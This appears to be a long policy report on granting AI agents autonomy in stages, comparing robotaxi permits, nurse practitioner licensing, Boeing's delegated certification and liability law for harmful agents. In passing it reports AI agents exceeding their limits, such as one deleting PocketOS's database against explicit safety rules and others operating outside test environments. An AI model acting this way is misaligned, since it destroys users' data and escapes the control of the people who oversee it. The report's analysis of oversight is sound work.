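Pony.AI fared better than Cruise after an earlier crash. In October 2021, its driving software shut down because of a rounding error, and the test car hit a road divider and a sign. The DMV withdrew the company's permit, and the company fixed the code. By late 2022 it had a permit again, with a safety driver required. The comparison is only suggestive, since Cruise's car dragged a woman along a street. But a company that expects to be able to regain its permit has less reason to hide a failure, and the DMV's new powers should help by allowing smaller penalties.

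### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) sets out the division of responsibility in British law. A government minister authorises each vehicle for self-driving and must identify the features that pass the Act's self-driving test. A car could therefore qualify as self-driving on motorways and still need an ordinary driver in town.

Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* summarises the two kinds of responsible organisation the Act creates. Every authorised vehicle needs an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If nobody on board is responsible for taking over, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

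The "user-in-charge" is a person in the driving seat who could take over. While the authorised feature is driving, this person cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light while they are reading, they haven't committed the offence. They must still take control when the system gives proper warning, and they remain responsible for things like insurance.

The immunity makes sense because someone legally allowed to stop watching the road can't take much care over the driving. It doesn't leave a gap in accountability, because the self-driving entity is responsible for the car instead.

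By late 2026, however, Britain had put only parts of this system into effect:

- In August 2025, only the Act's general provisions were in force, according to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* (2025).
- The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on May 15, 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* records.
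- In June 2026, the government published draft safety principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. The consultation closed on September 9.
- In July 2026, it presented rules to Parliament on how companies may market automated vehicles, Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports.

CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) forecasts full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027. No vehicles have been authorised yet, so no driver can use the immunity and no self-driving entity has had to answer for a crash. The Act is a carefully designed exchange, but it provides no evidence yet of how companies behave under such an arrangement.

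### What became of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot?

Mercedes-Benz accepted responsibility for the driving while its Drive Pilot system was on. Drive Pilot was a "Level 3" driving automation system, which means the car drives itself in set conditions but a person must be ready to take over. It went on sale in the United States in late 2023, and drivers could legally watch a film while it drove.

The conditions were limited to certain highways in California and Nevada, speeds under 40 mph, daylight, clear weather, and heavy traffic with a car ahead to follow, according to ArenaEV. EVMagz reports that the driver had to take control within 10 seconds of a request. Mercedes later raised the maximum speed in Germany to 95 km/h (59 mph).

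Mercedes then left Drive Pilot out of the 2026 versions of the S-Class and EQS, the two models that had offered it. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usability and supplier problems. Safe Self Drive's blog post *Mercedes Level 3 Drive Pilot Review* also cites the liability Mercedes had assumed, but the other accounts emphasise expensive laser sensors and weak demand. Liability was probably a smaller factor, since Mercedes had accepted it only for slow traffic in good weather.

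BMW is also dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year. According to S&P Global (2026), BMW's head of research and development said demand was not yet high enough to make such systems profitable. S&P Global puts the price of the technology at €6,000 to €7,000.

Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with a "Level 2++" system, which helps with navigation and driving but needs the driver's constant supervision, so responsibility for the driving returns to the customer. A carmaker can sell a very capable system this way without accepting the responsibility of Level 3, and it has little commercial reason to accept more unless buyers will pay for being allowed to look away from the road. Mercedes still sees a market for that, and told WardsAuto that it is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, which would give customers far more for their money.

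### How safe are Waymo's cars?

The newest study with an insurance industry connection is a July 2026 paper that Teoh and two colleagues wrote for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. They have submitted it to a journal. They compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a driver from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same areas and years. They left out freeways, which driverless Waymo cars didn't use at the time.

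Driverless car companies had to report even tiny scrapes, but people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted the "maybe" cases as crashes, which makes Waymo's record look worse.

| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
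| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo had 64 crashes, compared with about 203 expected at the overall human rate. The Austin figure is unreliable because it is based on only two Waymo crashes. The overall reduction is more reliable, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. It also changes little after adjusting for the mix of cities. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there gives a reduction of about 67%.

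Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than human drivers', but nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure. Waymo also had no fatal crashes. Human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so they would also have none about a third of the time.

Waymo's own research is consistent with these results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo says its analysis of those miles found 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. The two studies are only partly independent, because they cover many of the same miles and IIHS took its mileage from Waymo's published figures. IIHS's own contribution was deciding which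 crashes to count.

EVwire reports that Waymo has since published figures for more than 220 million miles, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes. The larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation, but IIHS's study ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover the newer miles.

Strong evidence shows that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in these areas, but the human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Under Britain's draft principles, a car should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver. That is a higher standard, and IIHS did not test Waymo against it.

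### Did accountability make the cars safer?

These studies compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. To measure the effect of accountability, researchers would need to compare Waymo with a company that had the same technology but lighter duties, and the data include no such company. The count of 64 crashes reflects the combined effect of Waymo's sensors, software, remote staff, permits and fear of losing those permits.

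Comparing states doesn't show whether California's permits made driverless cars safer. Waymo did better relative to human drivers in Phoenix than in San Francisco, even though Arizona doesn't use California's permits. But the two cities have different streets and different human benchmarks. Arizona's threshold for reporting property damage is $300, compared with $1,000 in California, which probably raises the human crash count in Phoenix. California's rules may also have made the cars in Phoenix safer, because a company that improves its software to keep its San Francisco permit would presumably install the same software elsewhere.

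Cruise looks like a better comparison, since it operated in San Francisco under the same permits. IIHS counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, 38 of them in 2023. But Cruise didn't publish its miles as Waymo does, so outsiders can't tell whether 38 crashes was high for the distance driven. Cruise's behaviour does show that these permits weren't enough to secure honest reports.

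The Cruise suspension also suggests that accountability might make roads safer without making any company more careful. If regulators remove the worst companies, average safety improves even if the others change nothing. The remaining company's good record would then partly reflect the removal of less safe companies.

California now requires every permit holder to report its miles, so researchers should eventually be able to calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors and see whether those rates change after the DMV imposes a restriction. They would still have to separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of any software updates the company made in the same months.

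## What do staged licences for people and firms show?

Researchers have only one company to study at the top stage of California's driverless car permits. Nurse practitioners are a far larger group. The United States has more than 200,000 of them, and their advanced training allows them to diagnose patients, order tests and prescribe drugs. Some states require them to have a formal agreement with a doctor, while others grant "full practice authority", which removes that requirement. Markowitz and Smith (2023), in *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm*, counted 34 states that had passed laws granting it. Because the states acted in different years, economists can compare what happened before and after each law.

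### California's two steps to independence

Some states grant independence only after a period of supervised work, set in hours, months or years. The California Health Care Foundation's *Transition-to-Practice Period Comparison* (2022) converts these periods to hours, counting a year as 2,000 hours.

California lets nurse practitioners become independent in two steps, according to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman. A nurse practitioner must first pass a national board examination, hold a certificate from an accredited national body, and complete three full-time years, or 4,600 hours, of direct patient care. They can then practise independently in settings such as hospitals, clinics and correctional treatment centres. After three more years in that role, they can apply to practise outside those settings, for example in their own office.

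According to guidance from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2023), the second period can also be 4,600 hours, the nurse must be in good standing, and nurses generally couldn't apply for the second step before January 1, 2026. The hours for the first step must come from the category of nursing in which the nurse wants the certificate, so years spent treating children don't qualify a nurse for independent psychiatric work.

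Apart from the examination, these gates mostly measure how long a person or firm has worked without serious trouble. Utah compares its AI's decisions with a doctor's, but California's rule sets no minimum rate of agreement between the nurse and a doctor.

### Similar results in clinics, worse ones in emergency departments

Mundinger and colleagues published the best-known randomised trial of nurse practitioners in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) in 2000. Their patients had come to an emergency room or urgent care centre in New York and needed a clinic for follow-up and continuing care. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a nurse practitioner or a doctor. According to Medical Economics, the nurses had an independent practice, could prescribe, and had the same productivity requirements as the doctors. After six months, patients with diabetes or asthma were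 doing equally well in both groups, and patients with high blood pressure had lower diastolic readings under the nurses.

Harold Sox, a doctor who wrote an editorial in the same issue, called the evidence that the two professions are interchangeable "far from convincing", according to FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000). The American Medical Association (AMA) objected that most of the patients were healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women, according to California Healthline's *JAMA*. The AMA represents doctors and has an interest in the answer, but it was right that the trial covered a narrow group.

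*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which began letting nurse practitioners work without supervision in December 2016. The nurse practitioners' patients stayed for 120 minutes on average, compared with 175 for the doctors' patients, but this simple comparison favours the nurse practitioners because they get healthier patients.

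To get around this, Chan and Chen used the staff rota. Departments set their rotas months ahead, so the number of nurse practitioners on duty when a patient arrives is close to random after adjusting for department, season, day of the week and hour. Patients are more likely to see a nurse practitioner when more are on duty, so the researchers compared patients who came on days with more and fewer of them to estimate the difference that seeing one made. By this estimate the nurse practitioners did worse, although they had at first appeared to do better.

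| | Mundinger and colleagues | Chan and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four community primary care clinics | 44 emergency departments |
| Period | 1995–1997 | 2017–2020 |
| Size | 1,316 patients | 1.1 million visits |
| Follow-up | Six months to a year | 30 days |
| Nurses compared with doctors | No significant difference in health or use of services | Stays 11% longer, cost 7% higher, preventable admissions 20% higher; no significant difference in deaths overall |

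Both findings could easily be true. A clinic nurse managing asthma can adjust the treatment at the next visit, whereas an emergency nurse has to decide within hours whether a stranger's chest pain is dangerous. Chan and Chen found that the gap in length of stay and cost was larger for patients who were sicker or had more illnesses, and the trial had few such patients.

The trial was also too small to detect a difference like the one in the emergency departments, where preventable admissions rose by 20%, from about 1.25% to about 1.5%. With 1,316 patients split evenly, those rates would produce about eight admissions in one group and ten in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

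Chan and Chen's correction for easier patients also matters for AI. If an agent hands its hardest cases to staff, a gate that compares its record with theirs will overstate how good the agent is.

Among nurses and doctors who had seen many more cases of the same diagnosis, the gap in length of stay was about half as large, but the gap in preventable admissions was no smaller. If that holds in other settings, a rule based on hours of experience is better for identifying nurses who work quickly than nurses who keep patients out of hospital.

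A professional title is also a rough guide to ability. In the latest version of their paper, Chan and Chen estimate that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would outperform a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time. Differences within each profession were larger than the average difference between them. Individual performance is much easier to measure for software than for nurses, and a regulator that could measure it cheaply would do better to use those measurements than job titles.

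Neither study compares supervised nurses with unsupervised ones, so neither shows what happens when a state removes supervision. Markowitz and Smith studied that directly and found no rise in malpractice payments for nurse practitioners, or in licensing penalties for safety or prescribing violations, after states granted full practice authority. Most mistakes never lead to a payment or a penalty, so the evidence against a large increase in serious harm is stronger than the evidence against a small one.

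### Who paid after doctors stopped supervising?

A supervising doctor may have to pay for a nurse's mistake if the patient shows that the doctor controlled the nurse's work or supervised it carelessly. This is easier to show where the law requires supervision. In *The Extraregulatory Effect of Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws on Physician Malpractice Rates*, McMichael, Safriet and Buerhaus (2017) tested whether doctors' liability falls when states drop the requirement. They used a national database of malpractice payments for incidents from 1999 to 2012, a period in which eight states gave nurse practitioners full independence.

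In states with full supervision of nurses and none of the main legal limits on malpractice claims, there were about 13 malpractice payments per 1,000 doctors. The rate was about 9 per 1,000, or 31% lower, where nurses were independent, and 26% lower where they needed supervision only to prescribe. We would expect this pattern if liability shifts from doctors to nurses as nurses are allowed to do more on their own.

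The effect may be smaller than estimated. It mostly disappears in states that cap damages for pain and suffering. In states with all three legal reforms that McMichael and colleagues studied, the estimate is an increase, though not a statistically significant one. Markowitz and Smith cite research finding that only 13.5% of paid claims against internal medicine doctors involved a failure to monitor subordinates such as nurses. A 31% drop across all doctors seems large by comparison, although some claims over nurses' mistakes may be recorded under other categories, such as missed diagnosis.

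Using data up to 2019, Markowitz and Smith found that liability payments fell by 21% to 24% for doctors and didn't rise for nurses. McMichael and colleagues didn't examine nurses' payments.

One explanation is that a single mistake often used to lead to two payments, one on the nurse's behalf and one on the doctor's, and independence removed only the doctor's. Injured patients might then receive less in total, which these counts don't measure. Markowitz and Smith also suggest that legal risk could make independent nurses more careful. If so, this could have offset some of the harm from losing supervision. But McMichael (2025) found in *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants* that nurses generally don't change how they care for patients when states relax the rules, which makes the second explanation less likely.

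A regulator that lets an AI work without a reviewing doctor should check who, if anyone, has taken on the doctor's share of the liability.

### Graduated driving licences and delayed harm

Graduated licensing gives new drivers more freedom in stages. A teenager typically starts by driving with an adult in the car, then drives alone with restrictions, such as no late-night trips, and finally gets a full licence. The case for protecting this group is strong. *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (Masten, 2011) reports that 16- and 17-year-olds have higher crash rates than drivers of any other age.

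Masten, Foss and Marshall found in a JAMA study the same year that these programmes lowered the rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-olds by 26%. But the rate among 18-year-olds, who no longer faced the restrictions, was 12% higher, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*.

The two percentages apply to different numbers of fatal crashes. If, without the programmes, 16-year-olds had 100 fatal crashes and 18-year-olds had 200, the programmes would prevent 26 in the younger group and add 24 in the older one, which would cancel nearly all of the benefit. If both groups started with the same number, about half of the benefit would remain.

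The study shows an association, so something else could have raised the rate among 18-year-olds. If the programmes did cause the rise, there are two likely reasons. Some teenagers may have waited until 18 to avoid the restrictions, and so started driving alone with little practice. Others may have gone through the programme but, because of its restrictions, had less experience of driving at night or with friends in the car.

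Both problems could occur with AI. A deployer may avoid a staged scheme if it can get the same freedom elsewhere, as programmers do when they switch Codex to Full Access. An agent that completes the early stages may have met few of the situations it will face later. Either way, a regulator that counts accidents only during the restricted stages would overestimate the scheme's benefit. The regulator would need to follow agents for some time after the last gate and count accidents among deployers that never joined.

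### Boeing's authority to certify its own planes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some companies do part of its certification work. A unit inside Boeing acts on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays the unit's members, though the FAA describes the unit as independent.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people (AP News, *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*, 2025). In both crashes, flight control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found in a September 2020 report that competition with Airbus had pressured Boeing to keep to its schedule and hold down costs. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. The committee also criticised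 the FAA's oversight, including cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems. An airworthiness certificate, the last step in production, confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA (2025) returned part of this power on September 29, 2025. Boeing and the FAA then issued certificates in alternating weeks for some planes of both types. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that production quality findings were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates. It returned the power in full on July 20, 2026.

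Alternating weeks make a better gate than a period without accidents, because the regulator can compare the company's judgement with its own on planes from the same factories. But Boeing's staff knew whose week it was and could have taken extra care during their own weeks. The FAA's announcement also gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how close the "comparable" results were.

The comparison also covered only production. A 737 MAX built correctly in 2018 could have passed a perfect final inspection and still been dangerous, because the fault was in its design. Boeing's record on finished planes is a good reason to let it certify them, but a much weaker reason to trust it to judge its own designs.

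The FAA took specific powers away from Boeing without ending the whole arrangement, an approach that would also be useful for AI. It renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years in May 2025, while its own inspectors were still issuing the airworthiness certificates. This gives a regulator a penalty it can realistically use against a company that is too important to close.

The second is that the FAA had inspectors who could take back the work of issuing certificates, so Boeing could go on delivering planes. A shop that has dismissed its refund clerks can't easily return to having a person approve every refund, whatever its contract says. A deployer should therefore have to keep enough trained staff to run the earlier stage again, or show how it would stop the service safely.

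Returning routine work to the company can also improve oversight. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they may find problems sooner. That benefit depends on the agency keeping the inspectors rather than cutting them to save money.

### Why the Pre-Cert pilot ended

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered extending similar trust to companies that make medical software, such as apps that help diagnose diseases. It normally reviews such products one at a time. In 2017, it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to test whether it could appraise the company first. A company that showed a strong "culture of quality" and monitored its products in use would then get a shorter review for each product.

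The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. Its final report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that the approach wasn't practical under existing law, for several reasons:

- A federal agency needs special approval to collect the same information from ten or more parties, and the pilot had only nine companies.
- The FDA could formally use only one review route, meant for new types of device, and few of the companies' products qualified.
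- Any special rules it made for a participant's device would also have covered similar devices from companies it had never appraised.
- It couldn't require participants to provide more information than the law already did. They volunteered a lot, but in forms that were hard to compare.

At least one expert warned the FDA early on that it lacked the legal authority, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

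Another problem, which a new law alone wouldn't fix, was that a well-run company can still make an app that misses a disease. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace checks on clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and that these checks were especially valuable for riskier or newer ones.

The appraisals were also too vague to support decisions. The FDA had started without fixed criteria because it didn't want to limit the design too early. Short summaries of an appraisal left its reviewers with more questions than before, and the FDA concluded that they needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or the full details.

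Every product in the pilot still went through the normal review, so the FDA never found out whether appraised companies would sell safe products after a shorter one. The pilot therefore doesn't show that trusting good companies is dangerous. The agency still thinks appraisals could shorten reviews, but says it would need new legislation to use them this way.

When OpenAI and Anthropic vet customers for their cybersecurity programmes, they also learn little about whether a customer's agent will stay inside the network it is meant to test. The FDA's experience suggests that a better questionnaire about the company wouldn't help much.

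### How an AI model differs from a licensed nurse

Nurses who lose their licence lose their livelihood and much of the value of years of training, so they have a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking. Suspending an AI model stops it from causing more harm, but its deployer and developer lose the money, so the deterrent has to work on them.

A nurse's skill also changes slowly, so a licence can last for years. But a developer can replace a model overnight, so evidence about it can go out of date much sooner, as with Doctronic's updates.

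A nurse also learns from the supervisor, so the 4,600 hours of patient care are training as well as a test. Most models will still repeat their mistakes after a doctor has checked 250 of their decisions, unless somebody uses the corrections to retrain them or change their instructions.

The largest difference is that AI models can be copied. Suppose that 1,000 nurses each have an independent 2% chance of misunderstanding a certain drug. About 20 of them will misunderstand it, usually between 11 and 29. If copies of one model with the same 2% chance treat the same patients instead, the expected number of mistreated patients is unchanged. But there is a 98% chance that the model treats everyone correctly and a 2% chance that it gets the drug wrong for every patient who needs it.

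A hospital can cope with 20 nurses who make prescribing errors, because colleagues and pharmacists will notice that their prescriptions look unusual. If an AI model makes the same error in every prescription, none looks unusual. An insurer or a regulator should therefore worry more about the model, even though its average error rate is no higher than the nurses'.

Copying also has advantages. Cases from every copy of a model are evidence about the same system, whereas one nurse's 4,600 hours are little evidence about any other nurse. If 1,000 copies each handle five cases a day, they produce 5,000 cases daily, so a regulator could, without much delay, require far more evidence than it could from a person. The developer can also correct every copy at once, while a health service would have to find and retrain each mistaken nurse.

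The 737 MAX is a closer comparison than nursing in this respect because every plane had the same flawed design. Aviation regulators approve a design separately from the factory that builds it and the airline that flies it. An AI scheme could similarly pair an autonomy certificate for the system with a longer-lasting approval for the deployer.

### What could carry over to the deployer?

A deployer resembles a licence holder more than a model does. It can lose money and permission, its habits change fairly slowly, and it chooses how much testing and supervision to pay for. Its licence could list the tasks it may give to an AI, as California's does with categories of nursing. A clinic that had safely used an AI for prescription renewals would then have to qualify again before using one to diagnose skin conditions.

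A company could also copy the FAA's alternating weeks fairly easily. It could have people decide a random half of cases and let the agent decide the rest, then compare the results. This would be a stronger test than Boeing's, as long as nothing in the agent's inputs revealed which cases were part of a comparison. Random assignment would also stop the agent from getting only the easy cases, a problem that Chan and Chen had to solve with staff rotas.

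The threat of losing a licence is harder to copy. A nurse has one career, but a large company may run hundreds of agents, and losing permission for one might barely affect it. A small company could close and start again under another name. Regulators could reduce both problems by also licensing the person in charge of the deployment, who would then have a career at stake, as a nurse does. That would be fair only if this person had the power to stop the agent and the budget to test it.

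## Who pays when a more autonomous agent causes harm?

A deployer can lose its licence without paying anything to the people its agent harmed. Whether those people get any money depends on liability law, insurance and contracts they may never have read.

Suppose a company runs a booking system for small guesthouses and lets an AI agent tidy the records without prior review. An employee asks the agent to remove duplicate bookings. The agent mistakes a summer's group reservations for duplicates and cancels them, and one guesthouse loses $60,000 in income.

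The employee who used the agent is unlikely to pay. Employers generally have to pay for harm their staff carelessly cause at work, and few booking clerks could afford $60,000.

The next party that might have to pay is the booking company, which deployed the agent. If a clerk had carelessly cancelled the bookings, the guesthouse could have sued the company for the clerk's negligence. But software has no legal personality, as the law firm Bristows points out in *Spotlight on agentic AI*, so it can't be negligent. The guesthouse has to find a careless decision by a person, such as letting the agent cancel bookings without testing it first. That is harder when people made fewer of the decisions.

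American and English courts are reluctant to award negligence damages to someone who has lost only money, with no injury or property damage. The guesthouse would therefore struggle to recover its losses from the model's developer, with which it has no contract. The terms of its contract with the booking company may largely determine who bears the loss.

### Can a company blame the agent?

California has the clearest rule against blaming the AI. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill that created the rule, Assembly Bill 316, passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0 and became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

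A letter from the University of San Diego urged the governor to sign the bill because injured people would otherwise have no recourse. It also claimed that even the bill's opponents agreed with the principle. If they did, the defence was probably weak already, and the law may have changed few outcomes.

The booking company would still have other defences, because the statute lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The company could argue that it had no reason to expect the error after 10,000 correct deletions, that the developer had changed the model without warning, or that the guesthouse ignored a week of cancellation emails. The standard of care stays the same. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that people are already responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill". The new law doesn't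 specify how much testing ordinary care requires before an agent runs unsupervised.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, takes a similar position. It warns businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that "if an AI agent does something illegal, you will be responsible". The law firm Cooley (2026) takes "you" to mean the business that deploys the agent, not the company that trained the model. According to SCL's *When AI Acts*, fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate consumers.

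The CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, although the laws it explains are. Those laws protect consumers, so they could help a guest whom the agent wrongly refused a refund, but they offer little to the guesthouse, which is a business.

On October 30, 2026, the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications, published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*. It explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for an individual, so it gives victims no new right to compensation.

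Three weeks earlier, Richard Nevinson, a director at the data protection regulator, had said more bluntly that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Neely (2026) recounts in *AI agents*. The regulator was making enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent agent tests, and had found nobody in breach. It also acknowledged that developers training models face technical difficulties in complying with data protection law, and it is discussing the law's limits with the government.

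In the United States, the most prominent statement came from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that on September 25, 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that if a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions.

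Companies don't always choose what their agents do. Brinsa points out that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke explicit safety rules. It did stay within the access its token allowed, though. People and organisations supply an agent's access even when they don't choose its actions, which suggests a better reason for holding companies responsible. But PocketOS hadn't realised what the token could do, so a court would still have to decide whether a careful company would have checked.

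Ferguson's remarks are not law either, as Brinsa stresses, and his record suggests he would treat some developers leniently. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, an AI writing service that customers could use to produce fake reviews. He thought a company should answer for a customer's misuse of a general-purpose product only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the customer would do. The FTC withdrew the Rytr order in 2025. On Ferguson's view, OpenAI would clearly answer for agents it was testing itself, but might not answer for an agent that a customer had configured badly.

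The FTC may soon have to apply these ideas. It has confirmed an investigation involving OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the investigation reportedly covers the companies' safety controls for agents and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

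### Who can prove what the agent did?

The guesthouse has to show that the agent cancelled the bookings, and usually that better precautions would have prevented the cancellations. Most of the evidence is in the booking company's logs, if the company kept any.

Many companies doubt that they could prove this themselves. In a February 2026 survey of 300 business leaders by the security firm Arkose Labs, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). Arkose sells protection against this kind of risk, and "very confident" is a high bar. Still, these companies control the logs, whereas the guesthouse may have only some cancellation emails.

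Zweifel-Keegan concludes from Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails that companies will need tamper-proof logs of approvals and permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, makes a similar argument and warns that most companies couldn't produce such a trail. But a detailed log can help the victim as much as the company, so a deployer that expects to be at fault may prefer to keep a vague one. Whoever grants the deployer more autonomy should therefore specify what it has to record.

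A victim may not know whom to sue. Arkose also examined AI agents' visits to websites and found that 97.7% of the visits it classed as legitimate carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. If a stranger's agent had damaged the guesthouse's own website, the owner might have been unable to identify a defendant.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are therefore a poor fit for agents, Zweifel-Keegan reports. If a company's agent breaks into someone else's server while trying to fix a fault, nobody may have intended the break-in.

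Gabriel Weil, another law professor, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable under existing law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His warning is too pessimistic as a general rule, because a victim could still argue that the company was negligent in releasing or supervising the agent. It is more plausible when the agent does something its deployer couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Similarly, Chesterman thinks the law can handle many of an agent's mistakes but has more difficulty when delegation turns into loss of control (2026, *They can book trips and manage work projects*).

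### What Europe will require of deployers anyway

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties for deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. The main ones are:

- Follow the provider's instructions for use.
- Assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.
- Check that any input data under the deployer's control is relevant to the system's purpose.
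- Monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, and report serious incidents.
- Keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months.
- Tell employees when the system will be used on them at work, and tell people when it helps make certain decisions about them.

Deployers were originally due to comply with the high-risk requirements by August 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance now gives the date as December 2, 2027. AIhub puts meaningful enforcement in 2027 to 2028, because AI built into products such as medical devices has more time to comply.

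Deployers get no extra freedom for meeting these duties. Once the duties apply, an employer will have to keep six months of logs whether a recruiter checks every decision its hiring agent makes or nobody checks any. A regulator that let the agent work unsupervised in return for those logs would gain nothing, because the employer would have to keep them anyway. The regulator would have to ask for something more, such as an outside audit, insurance or a promise to compensate applicants rejected by mistake, whatever the cause.

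The booking agent probably isn't high-risk, so Article 26 wouldn't apply to it. The article also gives victims no right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission later withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps and the case for new legislation in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

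The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, fills part of the gap. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even if no one proves negligence. But it compensates only individuals who suffer injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for work, so it doesn't cover the guesthouse's lost income.

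### How contracts move the cost

The guesthouse pays the booking company $1,200 a year under one contract, and the booking company pays the developer $6,000 under another. The table shows how different contract terms would divide the $60,000 if the booking company were liable for all of it.

| Contract terms | Guesthouse bears | Booking company bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits, and no claim on the developer | $0 | $60,000 | $0 |
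| Booking company owes the guesthouse at most a year's fees | $58,800 | $1,200 | $0 |
| No limit for the guesthouse; developer reimburses up to a year's fees | $0 | $54,000 | $6,000 |
| No limit for the guesthouse; developer gives a full indemnity | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Booking company's liability capped; developer reimburses up to a year's fees | $58,800 | $0 | $1,200 |

In the last row, the booking company runs an unsupervised agent and pays nothing when it fails. The guesthouse, which had no say in what the agent could do, bears 98% of the loss.

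Other, less visible terms can have the same effect. A developer's contract may make the customer responsible for everything an agent does through the customer's account, which would undermine the booking company's claim for reimbursement. The customer may also have to indemnify the developer, so if the guesthouse managed to sue the developer, the booking company would pay for that claim too. AI developers offer indemnities of their own, but the best-known ones cover copyright claims over a model's output and would not help here.

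Doctronic's reported terms combined a cap on damages with an arbitration clause. Such a clause can make a small claim too expensive to bring, even though it doesn't change the amount due.

Caps aren't necessarily unfair. A supplier that charges $1,200 a year can't promise unlimited compensation at that price, and a guesthouse that wants more protection might be able to pay for it. However, a small business usually has to accept standard terms, and may not know that an agent now handles its bookings. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in such terms, but the guesthouse would have to go to court to find out whether its cap qualifies.

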